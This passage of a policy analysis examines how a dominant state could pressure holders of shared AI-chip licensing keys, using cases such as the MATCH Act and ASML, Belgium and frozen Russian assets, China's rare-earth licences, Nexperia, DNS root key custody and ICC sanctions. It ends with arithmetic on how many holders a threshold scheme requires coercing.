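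This complaint also matters in practice because American officials depend on their Dutch counterparts to watch for diverted machines and investigate companies in the Netherlands. Such help would be harder to get if the Dutch government regarded the rules as illegitimate. The need for it was apparent that same month, when Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had accused ASML of getting around the restrictions and said that one of its most advanced machines had reached China, which ASML denied.

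The second objection is that stricter controls would make China replace foreign machines sooner, since Chinese firms responded to earlier controls with more research and development. This risk is probably greater for etching and deposition machines, where Chinese products are already close to the required standard, than for lithography. Japan might therefore permanently lose more business than the Netherlands, although the Dutch have protested more loudly.

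The bill partly allows for this, because equipment that China makes well and in quantity would not count as a chokepoint. The Senate bill sets the threshold at 75 percent of current demand from all countries of concern. But both original bills apply the test as of the date of enactment, so a machine could stay under control long after China had learned to make it. The House substitute drops that wording, which would let officials remove some equipment from control as Chinese industry caught up. Even then, allied companies would return to a market that Chinese suppliers had largely taken.

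### The Dutch campaign

The Netherlands first tried to show that the bill was unnecessary. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, whose members include Japan and South Korea. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that the government hoped this would convince Congress it was a reliable partner. The bill may thus have helped bring about a concession while still pending, though Congress did not drop it in response.

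By November the Dutch were speaking more bluntly. They formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) adds that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass and was working closely with Brussels, because the bill would affect the whole EU. Parliament backed ASML (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026).

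Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on 5 December. Sjoerdsma cut short a Gulf trip to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said before leaving.

These statements do not commit the Netherlands to a specific response. Sjoerdsma did not publicly describe the cabinet's preparations, and lobbying a foreign legislature is a mild form of resistance. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is a stronger option, but using it would require support from other member states. So far the European Commission has objected only in words. In early December its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another.

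ASML has a lot to lose in China, though less than it did. NL Times, citing the Dutch broadcaster NOS, reported in June that the company had earned €27 billion there over three years, or between 26 and 36 percent of its revenue. ASML expects China's share to be about 20 percent in 2026, partly because demand for AI chips has raised its sales elsewhere. Its third-quarter sales reached a record €11.7 billion, and net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier.

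IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. In early December, JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected Chinese sales of the less advanced machines to dry up if the bill took effect.

If revenue were the main consideration, the Dutch would have resisted most in 2023 and 2024, when China mattered more to ASML. They are resisting more now partly because the bill would go further than the earlier controls, but the way the US is applying pressure probably matters too. The US made its earlier requests in confidential talks, so Dutch ministers could present the resulting controls as their own security policy. They could not do that with a US law that set a deadline for their compliance, and any minister who accepted it would have to defend the concession to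 a parliament that had just backed ASML.

Japan has been much less visible, although the bill could affect Canon and Nikon as well as Tokyo Electron. Its government is not known to have mounted a public campaign like the Dutch one. It may be lobbying privately, or it may not want to argue with the United States, which defends it against China. Japan also has a reason to wait, because if the Dutch persuade Congress to weaken or drop the bill, Japanese companies will benefit without their government having quarrelled with the United States. Minority key holders would be similarly tempted to let another holder resist first, and if all of them waited, the dominant power could pressure them one at a time.

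### Is a threat more credible in law?

In 2024 Dutch and Japanese officials could reasonably doubt that the United States would carry out its threat, because the administration could settle for less than it asked, as it did over servicing. The MATCH Act would make such a settlement much harder. American negotiators could truthfully tell their counterparts that they had no authority to accept less, and waiting for a friendlier official would no longer help.

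The law would still leave the executive branch some discretion. Officials would decide which equipment beyond a minimum list counted as a chokepoint, and whether an ally's different rules had "the same practical effect" as American ones. None of the three texts sets a separate date for issuing the regulations that extend controls to an ally's companies, so a reluctant Commerce Department could work slowly. The House versions also apply a provision of existing law that shields export control decisions from most court challenges. That would make it hard for ASML to overturn the controls, and just as hard for a supporter of the law to force the department to act. Since the White House opposed the bill, allies might reasonably expect lenient enforcement, at least under this president.

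A fixed threat also works poorly for winning partial concessions. Suppose the Netherlands offered to end servicing at China's most advanced factories if ASML could keep selling older machines to the rest. An administration free to bargain might accept, since servicing is the largest remaining gap. Under the House substitute, the Netherlands would get neither the extension nor any later relief in return, because both depend on full alignment. A government that cannot meet the whole demand has little reason to meet any of it. American officials also could not easily make allowances for an ally's other problems, such as the threat of Chinese retaliation that Japan faced in 2024.

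Putting the threat into a bill also gives its targets time to fight it publicly. The Dutch have had eight months to lobby Congress and enlist the European Commission, which would have been harder against a private warning. Gallego's objection that the bill is too broad resembles theirs, but he may have his own reasons for it, so it is too early to credit the Dutch campaign with the possible delay.

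A dominant power could write a similar law for AI chip keys, one that cut off American chips to any country that had not signed a new ruleset within 240 days. The other key holders would probably have their best chance to resist before the law passed. After that, each would have to sign or lose the chips, and asking for more time would help little.

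## Holders that refused or retaliated

SWIFT, the Netherlands and Japan gave the United States much of what it asked for. Those cases are well known partly because the pressure worked, so they could make coercion look easier than it is. But in 2025, Belgium refused its European partners, China answered American pressure with a chokepoint of its own, and the Netherlands seized control of a Chinese-owned chipmaker and then backed down. These three disputes were chosen for contrast, so they don't show how often coercion succeeds.

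### Belgium and the frozen Russian assets

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in Europe. Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities and settles trades for banks and governments, had about €185 billion of these assets. In 2025 the European Commission proposed using them for a "reparations loan". The EU would borrow the cash from Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine without interest. Ukraine would repay the EU only if Russia paid reparations, and the EU would then repay Euroclear. Supporters argued that this was not confiscation, because Russia would keep its claim to the money.

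Germany, Poland, and the Nordic and Baltic states backed the plan, which would spare their treasuries, at least at first. The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, delayed it at a summit in October. In late November he called it "fundamentally wrong" in a letter, which *'Fundamentally wrong': Belgian prime minister doubles down on opposition to reparations loan* (Liboreiro, 2025) describes. He wanted the EU to borrow on the markets instead.

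De Wever's main fear was a lawsuit. Russia could claim damages under its investment treaty with Belgium, and a foreign tribunal might not accept the EU's argument that the loan was a lawful response to aggression. A judgment for the full €185 billion would equal about 30 percent of Belgium's annual economic output. Russia could also go after Euroclear's holdings in countries friendly to Moscow, and other governments might stop keeping their reserves in Europe. De Wever compared the risk to a plane crash, which is unlikely but disastrous.

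He said he might still agree if the other states gave "legally binding, unconditional, irrevocable, on-demand, joint and several guarantees". Under a joint and several guarantee, Belgium could demand the whole sum from any one guarantor. The Commission offered part of this. Its draft would have made arbitration awards unenforceable in the EU and covered damages up to the size of the loan for 16.5 years, according to Verfassungsblog's *Walking a Tightrope* (2025). Belgium wanted a higher limit and a longer period, because Russia would also claim interest, legal costs and lost investment returns. It also wanted the plan to include Russian assets held in other member states, and the Commission added about €25 billion of these.

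Belgium's partners had to decide whether they trusted their own legal advice enough to offer guarantees, which should have cost them little if the danger was as remote as supporters believed. But the safeguards proposed at the December summit did not satisfy Belgium and raised legal concerns in France and Italy, according to OSW's *A bitter compromise over the EU’s financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025). IntelliNews' *Reparation Loan vote fails, EU agree on Plan B €90bn loan instead* reported that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, also refused to vote for the plan.

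On 19 December EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion raised on the financial markets, which was close to what De Wever had proposed. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia let the others go ahead in return for an exemption from the costs. The Russian assets stayed frozen, and the leaders reserved the right to use them to repay the loan.

Belgium won without a formal veto over the central part of the plan. The Commission had designed the reparations loan so that a qualified majority could adopt it, which normally means 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The market loan that Belgium preferred required unanimity. Belgium's partners could probably have outvoted it, but that would have forced a small member to carry a risk that they were unwilling to insure fully. Every Belgian party from far left to far right supported the government, so the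 partners had no domestic opposition to work with.

The same dispute shows how a majority can remove a veto. The freeze on the assets had depended on a unanimous vote every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have ended it. On 12 December the EU put the freeze under an emergency economic provision that allows majority voting, and made it last until Russia stops the war and pays reparations. Other holders could remove a key holder's veto in the same way if they were able to move a decision under a different voting rule.

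Russia was also pressuring Belgium. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow that month, and OSW says European intelligence agencies reported attempts to intimidate Belgian politicians and financial executives. Belgium was doing what Moscow wanted on this point when it resisted its partners. De Wever's legal objections were serious, and he had raised them well before the lawsuit, but the public record does not show how much Russian threats added to his resistance. None of Belgium's partners is known to have threatened it with anything comparable to American sanctions on SWIFT.

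Russian courts ruled against Euroclear despite its refusal. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered it to pay about €220 billion for having frozen the assets at all. Reuters reported in July that its appeal had failed, in *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*. Russia cannot enforce the ruling in the EU, but it could try to seize Euroclear's assets in China, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan. Landauro's *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim* reports that Euroclear has sued the bank in Belgium to block enforcement.

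The pressure continued in August 2026, when Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the EU to reconsider using the assets. Euronews' *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets* (2026) quotes the reply of the Belgian foreign minister, Maxime Prévot: "The reasons behind our opposition have not magically disappeared." The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials were considering a new EU body to take custody of the assets from Euroclear. This might relieve Belgium of its liability, but it would also take away its leverage.

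De Wever said in October that he was certain the Commission would not propose it. A colleague had told him he had gone over the debate "with a flamethrower", according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate on Russian assets* (2026). Ukraine still needed money, but in November EU leaders failed to agree on a further €45 billion loan. Twenty-four governments supported it, enough to approve the loan itself, but the budget guarantee behind it needed all 27.

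Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had tried to win over the other three by refusing to agree to the EU's next seven-year budget unless every member joined the loan. Slovakia's prime minister called this "blackmail", and the Czech prime minister wanted €3.2 billion restored to his country's share of the budget first. Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, judged that the tactic had backfired. Holding up the budget hurt Germany as well as the holdouts, because Germany wanted one too. Leaders are due to try again on 17 and 18 December, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026).

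### China's rare-earth licences

China, unlike Belgium, could hurt the country pressing it, because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and almost all of some of the heavier ones. These metals are used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The rule covered every destination, but it followed new American tariffs on Chinese goods, which soon reached 145 percent. Licences came slowly, and within weeks Ford ran short of magnets and had to stop production at a plant in Chicago.

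The two governments agreed to a truce in May, then accused each other of breaking it. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted the restriction in July after China promised to approve rare-earth exports faster. That month Washington also let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip it had blocked from export in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the decision to the agreement over rare-earth magnets.

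On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the "affiliates rule", which extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. The rule would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced export licensing for five more rare earths. It also claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign-made magnets and materials if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This claim closely resembled the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules that had been applied to ASML's machines.

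Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but he and President Xi Jinping settled at the end of October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade, and suspended new port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans, but it kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

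Both sides made concessions. The United States had long maintained that its export controls were a matter of national security and not negotiable in trade talks, yet it suspended one in return for minerals. China's leverage may shrink because the United States and its allies are now funding mines and refineries outside China. But new refining capacity takes years to build, and carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks.

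### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sends about 70 percent of its output to a plant in Dongguan, China, for packaging, the step that turns pieces of wafer into usable chips.

The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, and the coming affiliates rule threatened to extend the restrictions to Nexperia. An Amsterdam court later published rare direct evidence of American pressure, the minutes of a June 2025 meeting between American export control officials and the Dutch foreign ministry. The Americans said that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would almost certainly have to be replaced before the company could get an exemption.

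On 30 September, one day after the affiliates rule appeared, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions under a Cold War law that had never been used before. In early October the court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under independent management. Karremans said he had acted because of serious failures of governance and a risk that Nexperia's technology would leave Europe, and he denied acting for the United States. His denial has some support, since Nexperia's own European managers had brought the court case, accusing Zhang of making the company buy far more wafers than it needed from another firm he controlled. American pressure may have affected the timing more than the decision.

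On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting. The chips cost very little, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them and cannot quickly approve substitutes. Honda cut production in North America, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop some lines.

Talks between Washington and Beijing eased the dispute. On 1 November the White House said China would let Nexperia's exports resume, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule, which removed the threat to the company. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called this a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the judges ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech therefore did not regain control of Nexperia, and the company's Dutch and Chinese parts stopped working together normally.

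A key holder could end up in the same position. If it signs under American pressure, a rival may punish it, and the United States may then settle with that rival on terms that make its signature pointless. The Netherlands at least had court orders that its government could not withdraw as a concession.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument (Regulation 2023/2675), in force since December 2023, is meant to give member states a counter-threat that most of them lack alone. Unlike the blocking statute and INSTEX, it allows the EU to retaliate against the coercing country.

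The law applies when a country outside the EU uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The MATCH Act appears to fit this definition, although the United States would say that it was protecting its security. A threat to withdraw troops would not fit, because it does not concern trade or investment.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time limit |
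|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | 4 months |
| Declare it to be coercion | Member governments, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Negotiate and, if that fails, choose a response | European Commission, subject to a vote by a committee of member states | 6 months |

No single member can block the process, but four or more states with over 35 percent of the EU's population can. Besides imposing tariffs, the EU can restrict imports, exports, foreign investment and trade in services. It can also shut companies out of public contracts, limit their access to its financial markets, or suspend some of their intellectual property rights. These measures could reach American technology and finance companies, which tariffs on goods would barely affect.

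The instrument's full process can take about a year, but a coercer may need only days. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on eight European countries, including Denmark, from 1 February. He said the rate would rise to 25 percent in June and stay there until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. This was a clear case for the instrument, and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for its use, but other governments preferred to talk first. The EU also had tariffs ready on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament stopped work on approving a trade deal with the United States.

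Trump dropped the tariffs on 21 January, after meeting Mark Rutte, the NATO secretary general and former Dutch prime minister, and announcing the outline of an agreement on Arctic security. Denmark did not sell Greenland. The European threats may have helped, but share prices had also fallen sharply the day before and some members of Trump's party opposed him. The EU had not begun the formal procedure for using the instrument, and is not known to have used it against any country by early December 2026.

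### What made refusal possible

The holders that refused or retaliated had different kinds of protection. China's counter-threat took effect faster than the United States could find other suppliers. It worked twice, against American industry and, through Nexperia, against European carmakers. Most minority key holders would have no comparable threat. The Netherlands has ASML, but cutting off American chipmakers would hurt ASML and Dutch relations with Washington at least as much as it hurt the chipmakers.

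Belgium had no counter-threat, but its refusal was believable because agreeing might have ruined it, and it could set terms for changing its mind. SWIFT's incentives were the opposite in 2018, because refusing was more dangerous than agreeing. A state that would be legally liable for damage caused by its signature might be able to refuse as Belgium did, provided that the liability was real and the other holders were unwilling to cover it.

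Outside support helped Belgium and Denmark. Italy and France had their own reasons to doubt the reparations loan, and Denmark's neighbours faced the same tariffs as Denmark. SWIFT had the EU's support in 2018 but still gave in. Allies' sympathy therefore seems to matter less than their ability to share the losses or withhold something the coercer needs.

Divisions among those applying the pressure also mattered. Belgium's partners agreed that Russia should pay but disagreed about who would pay if the plan went wrong. The United States wanted both to restrict Chinese companies and to obtain magnets, and it put the magnets first. By contrast, Congress and the Treasury were largely united over Iran's banks in 2012. None of these conditions guarantees success, and several usually occurred together, so three cases are too few to separate their effects.

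### How often sanctions threats work

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg (2007) studied 204 episodes of sanctions between the First World War and 2000 and judged 34 percent at least partly successful. When the coercer wanted only a modest change of policy, about half of the episodes succeeded. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the book had found in 115 cases. He accepted only five, mainly because he thought military force had settled many of the others.

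Both works deal mostly with sanctions that governments actually imposed. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner argued that this focus leaves out the most successful coercion, because a target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions begin. He found that many American attempts ended at the threat stage, and that these produced larger concessions than imposed sanctions did. The 2012 threat to SWIFT's directors is a good example.

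An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a government makes 100 private demands and 50 targets agree at once. It publicly threatens the other 50, and 20 give in. It then imposes sanctions on the remaining 30, and six give in.

| Cases counted | Concessions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions imposed | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Public threats | 26 of 50 | 52% |
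| All demands | 76 of 100 | 76% |

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) reduced the problem by including threats that were never carried out in their dataset of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. But they relied on public records and news reports, so a warning kept private, as the American requests to the Dutch were meant to be, would usually be missing. The dataset also contains many ordinary trade disputes, in which conceding is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up control over a country's AI chips would be.

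Success rates can also be biased in the opposite direction, because governments tend to avoid threatening targets that look likely to resist or retaliate. A high success rate may therefore mean only that they choose their targets well. A dominant power that needed one particular key holder's signature could not choose an easier target, so its chances might be worse than the averages suggest. If it needed only some of the holders, it could start with the weakest.

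## Pressure on individual custodians

A state that held a share of an AI chip licensing key would keep that share in a device at a physical location, and a few people would be able to use it. A dominant power could threaten those people or seize the device, as well as threatening their government. American senators tried something similar in 2012 with a sanctions bill that targeted SWIFT's directors. The United States has also put pressure on the man who ran the internet's root, officials of the International Criminal Court and an American AI company.

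### Jon Postel and the root servers

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level is the root zone, a file that lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .org or .nl. In early 1998 Network Solutions, a US government contractor, published this file on one root server, and the operators of 12 others copied it. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, coordinated the system as head of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) under a Defense Department contract, according to Tech Monitor.

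On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed other operators and asked them to copy the file from his own server instead. He called this a "small step" in changing how the internet was managed. The file's contents stayed the same, so users noticed nothing, but the change could eventually have let him add new domain endings without Network Solutions. Eight of the 12 operators did as he asked, according to Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012), though Tech Monitor counted five.

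The White House was about to publish its own plan for the root. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's internet adviser, called Postel and told him to undo the change. Magaziner later said he had warned Postel of possible criminal charges, although it is unclear what law Postel would have broken. John Gilmore, who served with Postel on the board of the Internet Society, remembers a different threat. *Jon Postel's papers* (Carpenter, 2025) reproduces a message in which Gilmore says that university lawyers were on the call and that Magaziner told Postel to put the servers back "or you'll never work on the Internet again".

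On 3 February, six days after his first email, Postel told the operators to return to the old arrangement because the "test" was complete. His first email had not mentioned a test. According to Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, Magaziner said in a taped interview that Postel himself had suggested the word to save face.

Gilmore is not a neutral witness, since he was trying to launch new domain endings in competition with Network Solutions, and he does not say that he heard the call. But Magaziner's own account includes a threat, and Postel gave way within days. Postel depended on a government contract and a university job, and no other government was protecting him. A dozen organisations ran the root servers, but most of them were following Postel's instructions, so Magaziner had to frighten only him.

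### How the root signing key is kept

The United States gave up its formal oversight of the root in 2016. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, now manages it through an affiliate that still uses the IANA name. Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers check that answers from the root are genuine. These checks depend on one private key, the root key signing key. ICANN's staff use it to approve a second key, which the American company Verisign uses to sign the root zone.

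ICANN keeps copies of the root key in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The copies are stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it. About every three months, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a filmed signing ceremony, according to *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020). On 12 August 2026, they met in El Segundo to approve Verisign's key for the last quarter of the year (*Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026).

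Seven volunteers called Crypto Officers serve each site, and the module needs smart cards belonging to three of them to sign. None of the seven may have ties to ICANN or Verisign. At a ceremony, two designated people together unlock a secure room that contains two safes. One holds the module, and the other holds deposit boxes, each containing an officer's smart card. Officers take home only the metal keys to the boxes, not the cards (RIPE NCC, 2020). They insert the cards into the module one at a time, check that the request from Verisign is the right one, and let the module sign it.

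The cards offer little protection against someone who physically obtains them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every card to 11223344 and publishes it. The policy also requires each site to store everything needed to activate its modules.

Seven other volunteers hold recovery shares, in case every module fails. Any five of them can combine their shares to rebuild a second secret key, which unlocks encrypted backups of the root key. They must prove once a year that they still have their shares. They keep the shares away from the sites, but the backups stay in the safes in California and Virginia.

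| Item | Where it is | What using it normally requires |
|---|---|---|
| Root signing key | Modules at both US sites | Cards of 3 of the site's 7 officers |
| Smart cards | Deposit boxes at the same sites | The officers' metal keys |
| Encrypted backups | Equipment safes at the same sites | 5 of 7 recovery shares |
| Recovery shares | With seven people around the world | Access to a backup |

### What the officers' nationalities protect against

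IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names the 14 Crypto Officers and seven recovery shareholders, who in late 2026 came from 17 countries. Only three of the 21 were from the United States, and one of those was a Crypto Officer. No country had more than one officer at either site. A government that could command its own citizens would therefore still need the cards of at least two foreigners.

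The design of ICANN's key ceremonies makes it hard for any one government, or a few dishonest insiders, to use the key secretly. ICANN's board says one purpose of the design is to reduce the risk of collusion. Foreign officers also make the ceremonies more credible to people who distrust the United States, because these officers can see what the module signs and report anything suspicious.

However, the officers cannot stop ICANN from signing. Five of a site's seven officers would have to stay away to leave too few cards for a normal ceremony. If officers cannot attend and the existing signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows the staff to drill open the deposit boxes and sign on camera. If the staff cannot reach either site, they may create a temporary key elsewhere.

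ICANN has used some of these methods. According to ICANN (2020), staff had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned. In February 2020 a safe's lock failed the day before a ceremony, and opening it took about 20 hours of work over two days. Then the pandemic stopped most officers from travelling. Four volunteers transferred their credentials to staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony while they watched online. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020), only seven people were due to be in the secure facility, and they planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

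These were sensible precautions against accidents, and the officers cooperated. But the same methods would work if they objected. A key share gives its holder a veto only if nobody can use the hardware without it. Here ICANN controls the hardware, and the United States has jurisdiction over both ICANN and the buildings.

American officials with a court order, or enough force, could take the modules and the cards together. They could also refuse visas to foreign officers, but ICANN's staff would then probably drill open the boxes, and the signing would go ahead without the foreign witnesses. Since Verisign signs the contents of the root zone with its own key, a government that wanted to change those contents might pressure Verisign rather than the officers. There is no public record of the United States trying any of this.

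Davies, who runs IANA's operations at ICANN, asked in 2020 whether both sites should remain in the United States. He wrote that sites elsewhere might make it easier to hold ceremonies when travel is difficult, but they would cost more and give attackers more targets. Equipment would also sit unused for longer at each site, giving someone more time to tamper with it unnoticed.

A government might gain little by seizing the DNS root key, because operators around the world could notice and configure their systems to trust a different key. ICANN replaced the key in 2018 and planned a second replacement for 2026 (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*). Switching an AI chip to a different key would be harder if its maker had permanently installed the public key at the factory.

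If states sharing control of AI chips kept a joint key in one building, the host state could seize it regardless of the cardholders' nationalities. The states could avoid this by each keeping a private key at home and having every chip count the signatures. An official who seized one state's device could then produce only one signature.

### Sanctions on International Criminal Court officials

The United States can still pressure custodians who hold a key share abroad. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, sits in The Hague, and neither the United States nor Israel is among its 125 member states. In 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned ICC officials for investigating Americans and Israelis, starting with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February and adding others over the rest of the year. IO+'s *How U.S. sanctions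 are luring Europe into a digital trap* later counted at least 12 judges, two deputy prosecutors and a staff member besides Khan.

The sanctions bar these officials from the United States, freeze any assets they have there and forbid American people and companies to provide them with services. Khan had his bank accounts closed and lost his Microsoft email address, the Associated Press reported. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost the use of her credit cards. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, told members of the European Parliament that it was sometimes impossible to buy a plane ticket without cards, according to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*.

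Companies such as Expedia cancelled the bookings of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, even for hotels in France (his account in *Le Monde*, relayed in heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*). The sanctions also affected officials' families. Courthouse News reported that some officials' children had lost their American visas, and that when Khan sent his former wife money for their children, her bank account was frozen.

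European companies did some of this damage themselves. A European bank may close a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its American business, even though the sanctions do not directly apply to the bank (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Many companies left Iran in 2018 for the same reason.

Despite these losses, the judges said the sanctions would not influence their decisions, The Jerusalem Post reported. The court's public rulings in 2025 support this claim. On 15 December its appeals judges rejected an Israeli challenge to the investigation, and three days later the United States sanctioned two more judges. But rulings cannot show whether prosecutors delayed or dropped cases they had not yet made public.

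The court's member states gave the judges little practical protection from these effects. Guillou went to Brussels to ask the EU to block the sanctions, according to JusticeInfo's *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. He said the worst problems were with services that had no European alternative. The EU's blocking statute might discourage a French bank from closing his account, but it could not make an American card network process his payments.

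The ICC's experience suggests that committed people can withstand severe personal pressure. But judges take office expecting to anger governments, and they can point to a legal duty when they refuse to change a ruling. An engineer who looks after a key share may have no such duty and can resign. If enough custodians resigned and their governments could not replace them quickly, a dominant power would achieve a forced block.

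Sanctions can also stop a willing custodian from working. A sanctioned Crypto Officer could not enter the United States to attend a root ceremony, and ICANN, as an American organisation, would probably have to replace that person. Custodians who could sign in their own countries would avoid the travel ban but might still lose their bank accounts, email and American software they needed for the job.

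### The order to Anthropic

A state can act much faster against a company on its own territory. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company based in San Francisco, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling the models.

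Little in the government's stated policy had foreshadowed its order to Anthropic. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for new AI models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as the Center for American Progress points out. The government did not publish the order to Anthropic, which the company said cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

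The order's legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law, because it restricted people's use of a model rather than the transfer of the underlying technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that in May 2025 the same administration had rescinded a rule that would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

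The models went offline despite these doubts. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lawfare reported in October that both models had returned on 1 July. By comparison, the Dutch took almost 11 months to match the American controls on chipmaking machines.

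The order required Anthropic to stop providing something, which in a key scheme would be a forced block. The United States might need different legal powers to make a company produce a signature against its will, so the case is weaker evidence about forced approvals. But a block is powerful when licences expire, because chips could shut down during a legal dispute over the order's validity. A foreign government that stored its key share with an American cloud company could lose access to it if the company received a similar order, even if no one threatened the government directly.

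## How many key holders a dominant power would need to coerce

A dominant power that coerces one key holder can obtain or prevent one signature. Whether that is enough depends on the signing threshold, how many key shares the power already holds, and whether it wants to force a decision through or block one.

### The two counts

Suppose there are n equal shares and any k of them can produce a valid signature. The dominant power holds s shares. Every other holder has one share and opposes what the power wants.

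To force an approval, the power needs k signatures and supplies s of them itself, so it must coerce k − s other holders. To block an approval, it must keep at least n − k + 1 of the n shares unused, so that fewer than k are available for signing. It withholds its own s shares, so it must coerce n − k + 1 − s other holders.

If a new rule needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. With seven votes and a threshold of five, that is three, because if only two states refuse, the other five can still sign. Aarne and Petrie, discussing votes among states, put the number at n − k, which is one too few.

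The two counts add up to (k − s) + (n − k + 1 − s) = n + 1 − 2s, which does not depend on the threshold k. Raising k by one means the power must coerce one more holder to force an approval and one fewer to force a block. With seven shares, one of them held by the dominant power, the total is always six.

| Threshold | Others to coerce for a forced approval | Others to coerce for a forced block |
|---|---|---|
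| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6-of-7 | 5 | 1 |
| 7-of-7 | 6 | 0 |

The cryptographer Adi Shamir saw this trade-off when he introduced threshold schemes in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), warning that a veto for every member "can paralyze the activities of the group". To store a secret key safely, he suggested splitting it into n = 2k − 1 shares, any k of which can recover it. With seven shares the threshold is four, so the owner can lose three and still recover the key, while a thief who steals three learns nothing about it. This threshold also makes the two kinds of coercion equally hard, since each requires coercing four of the seven holders.

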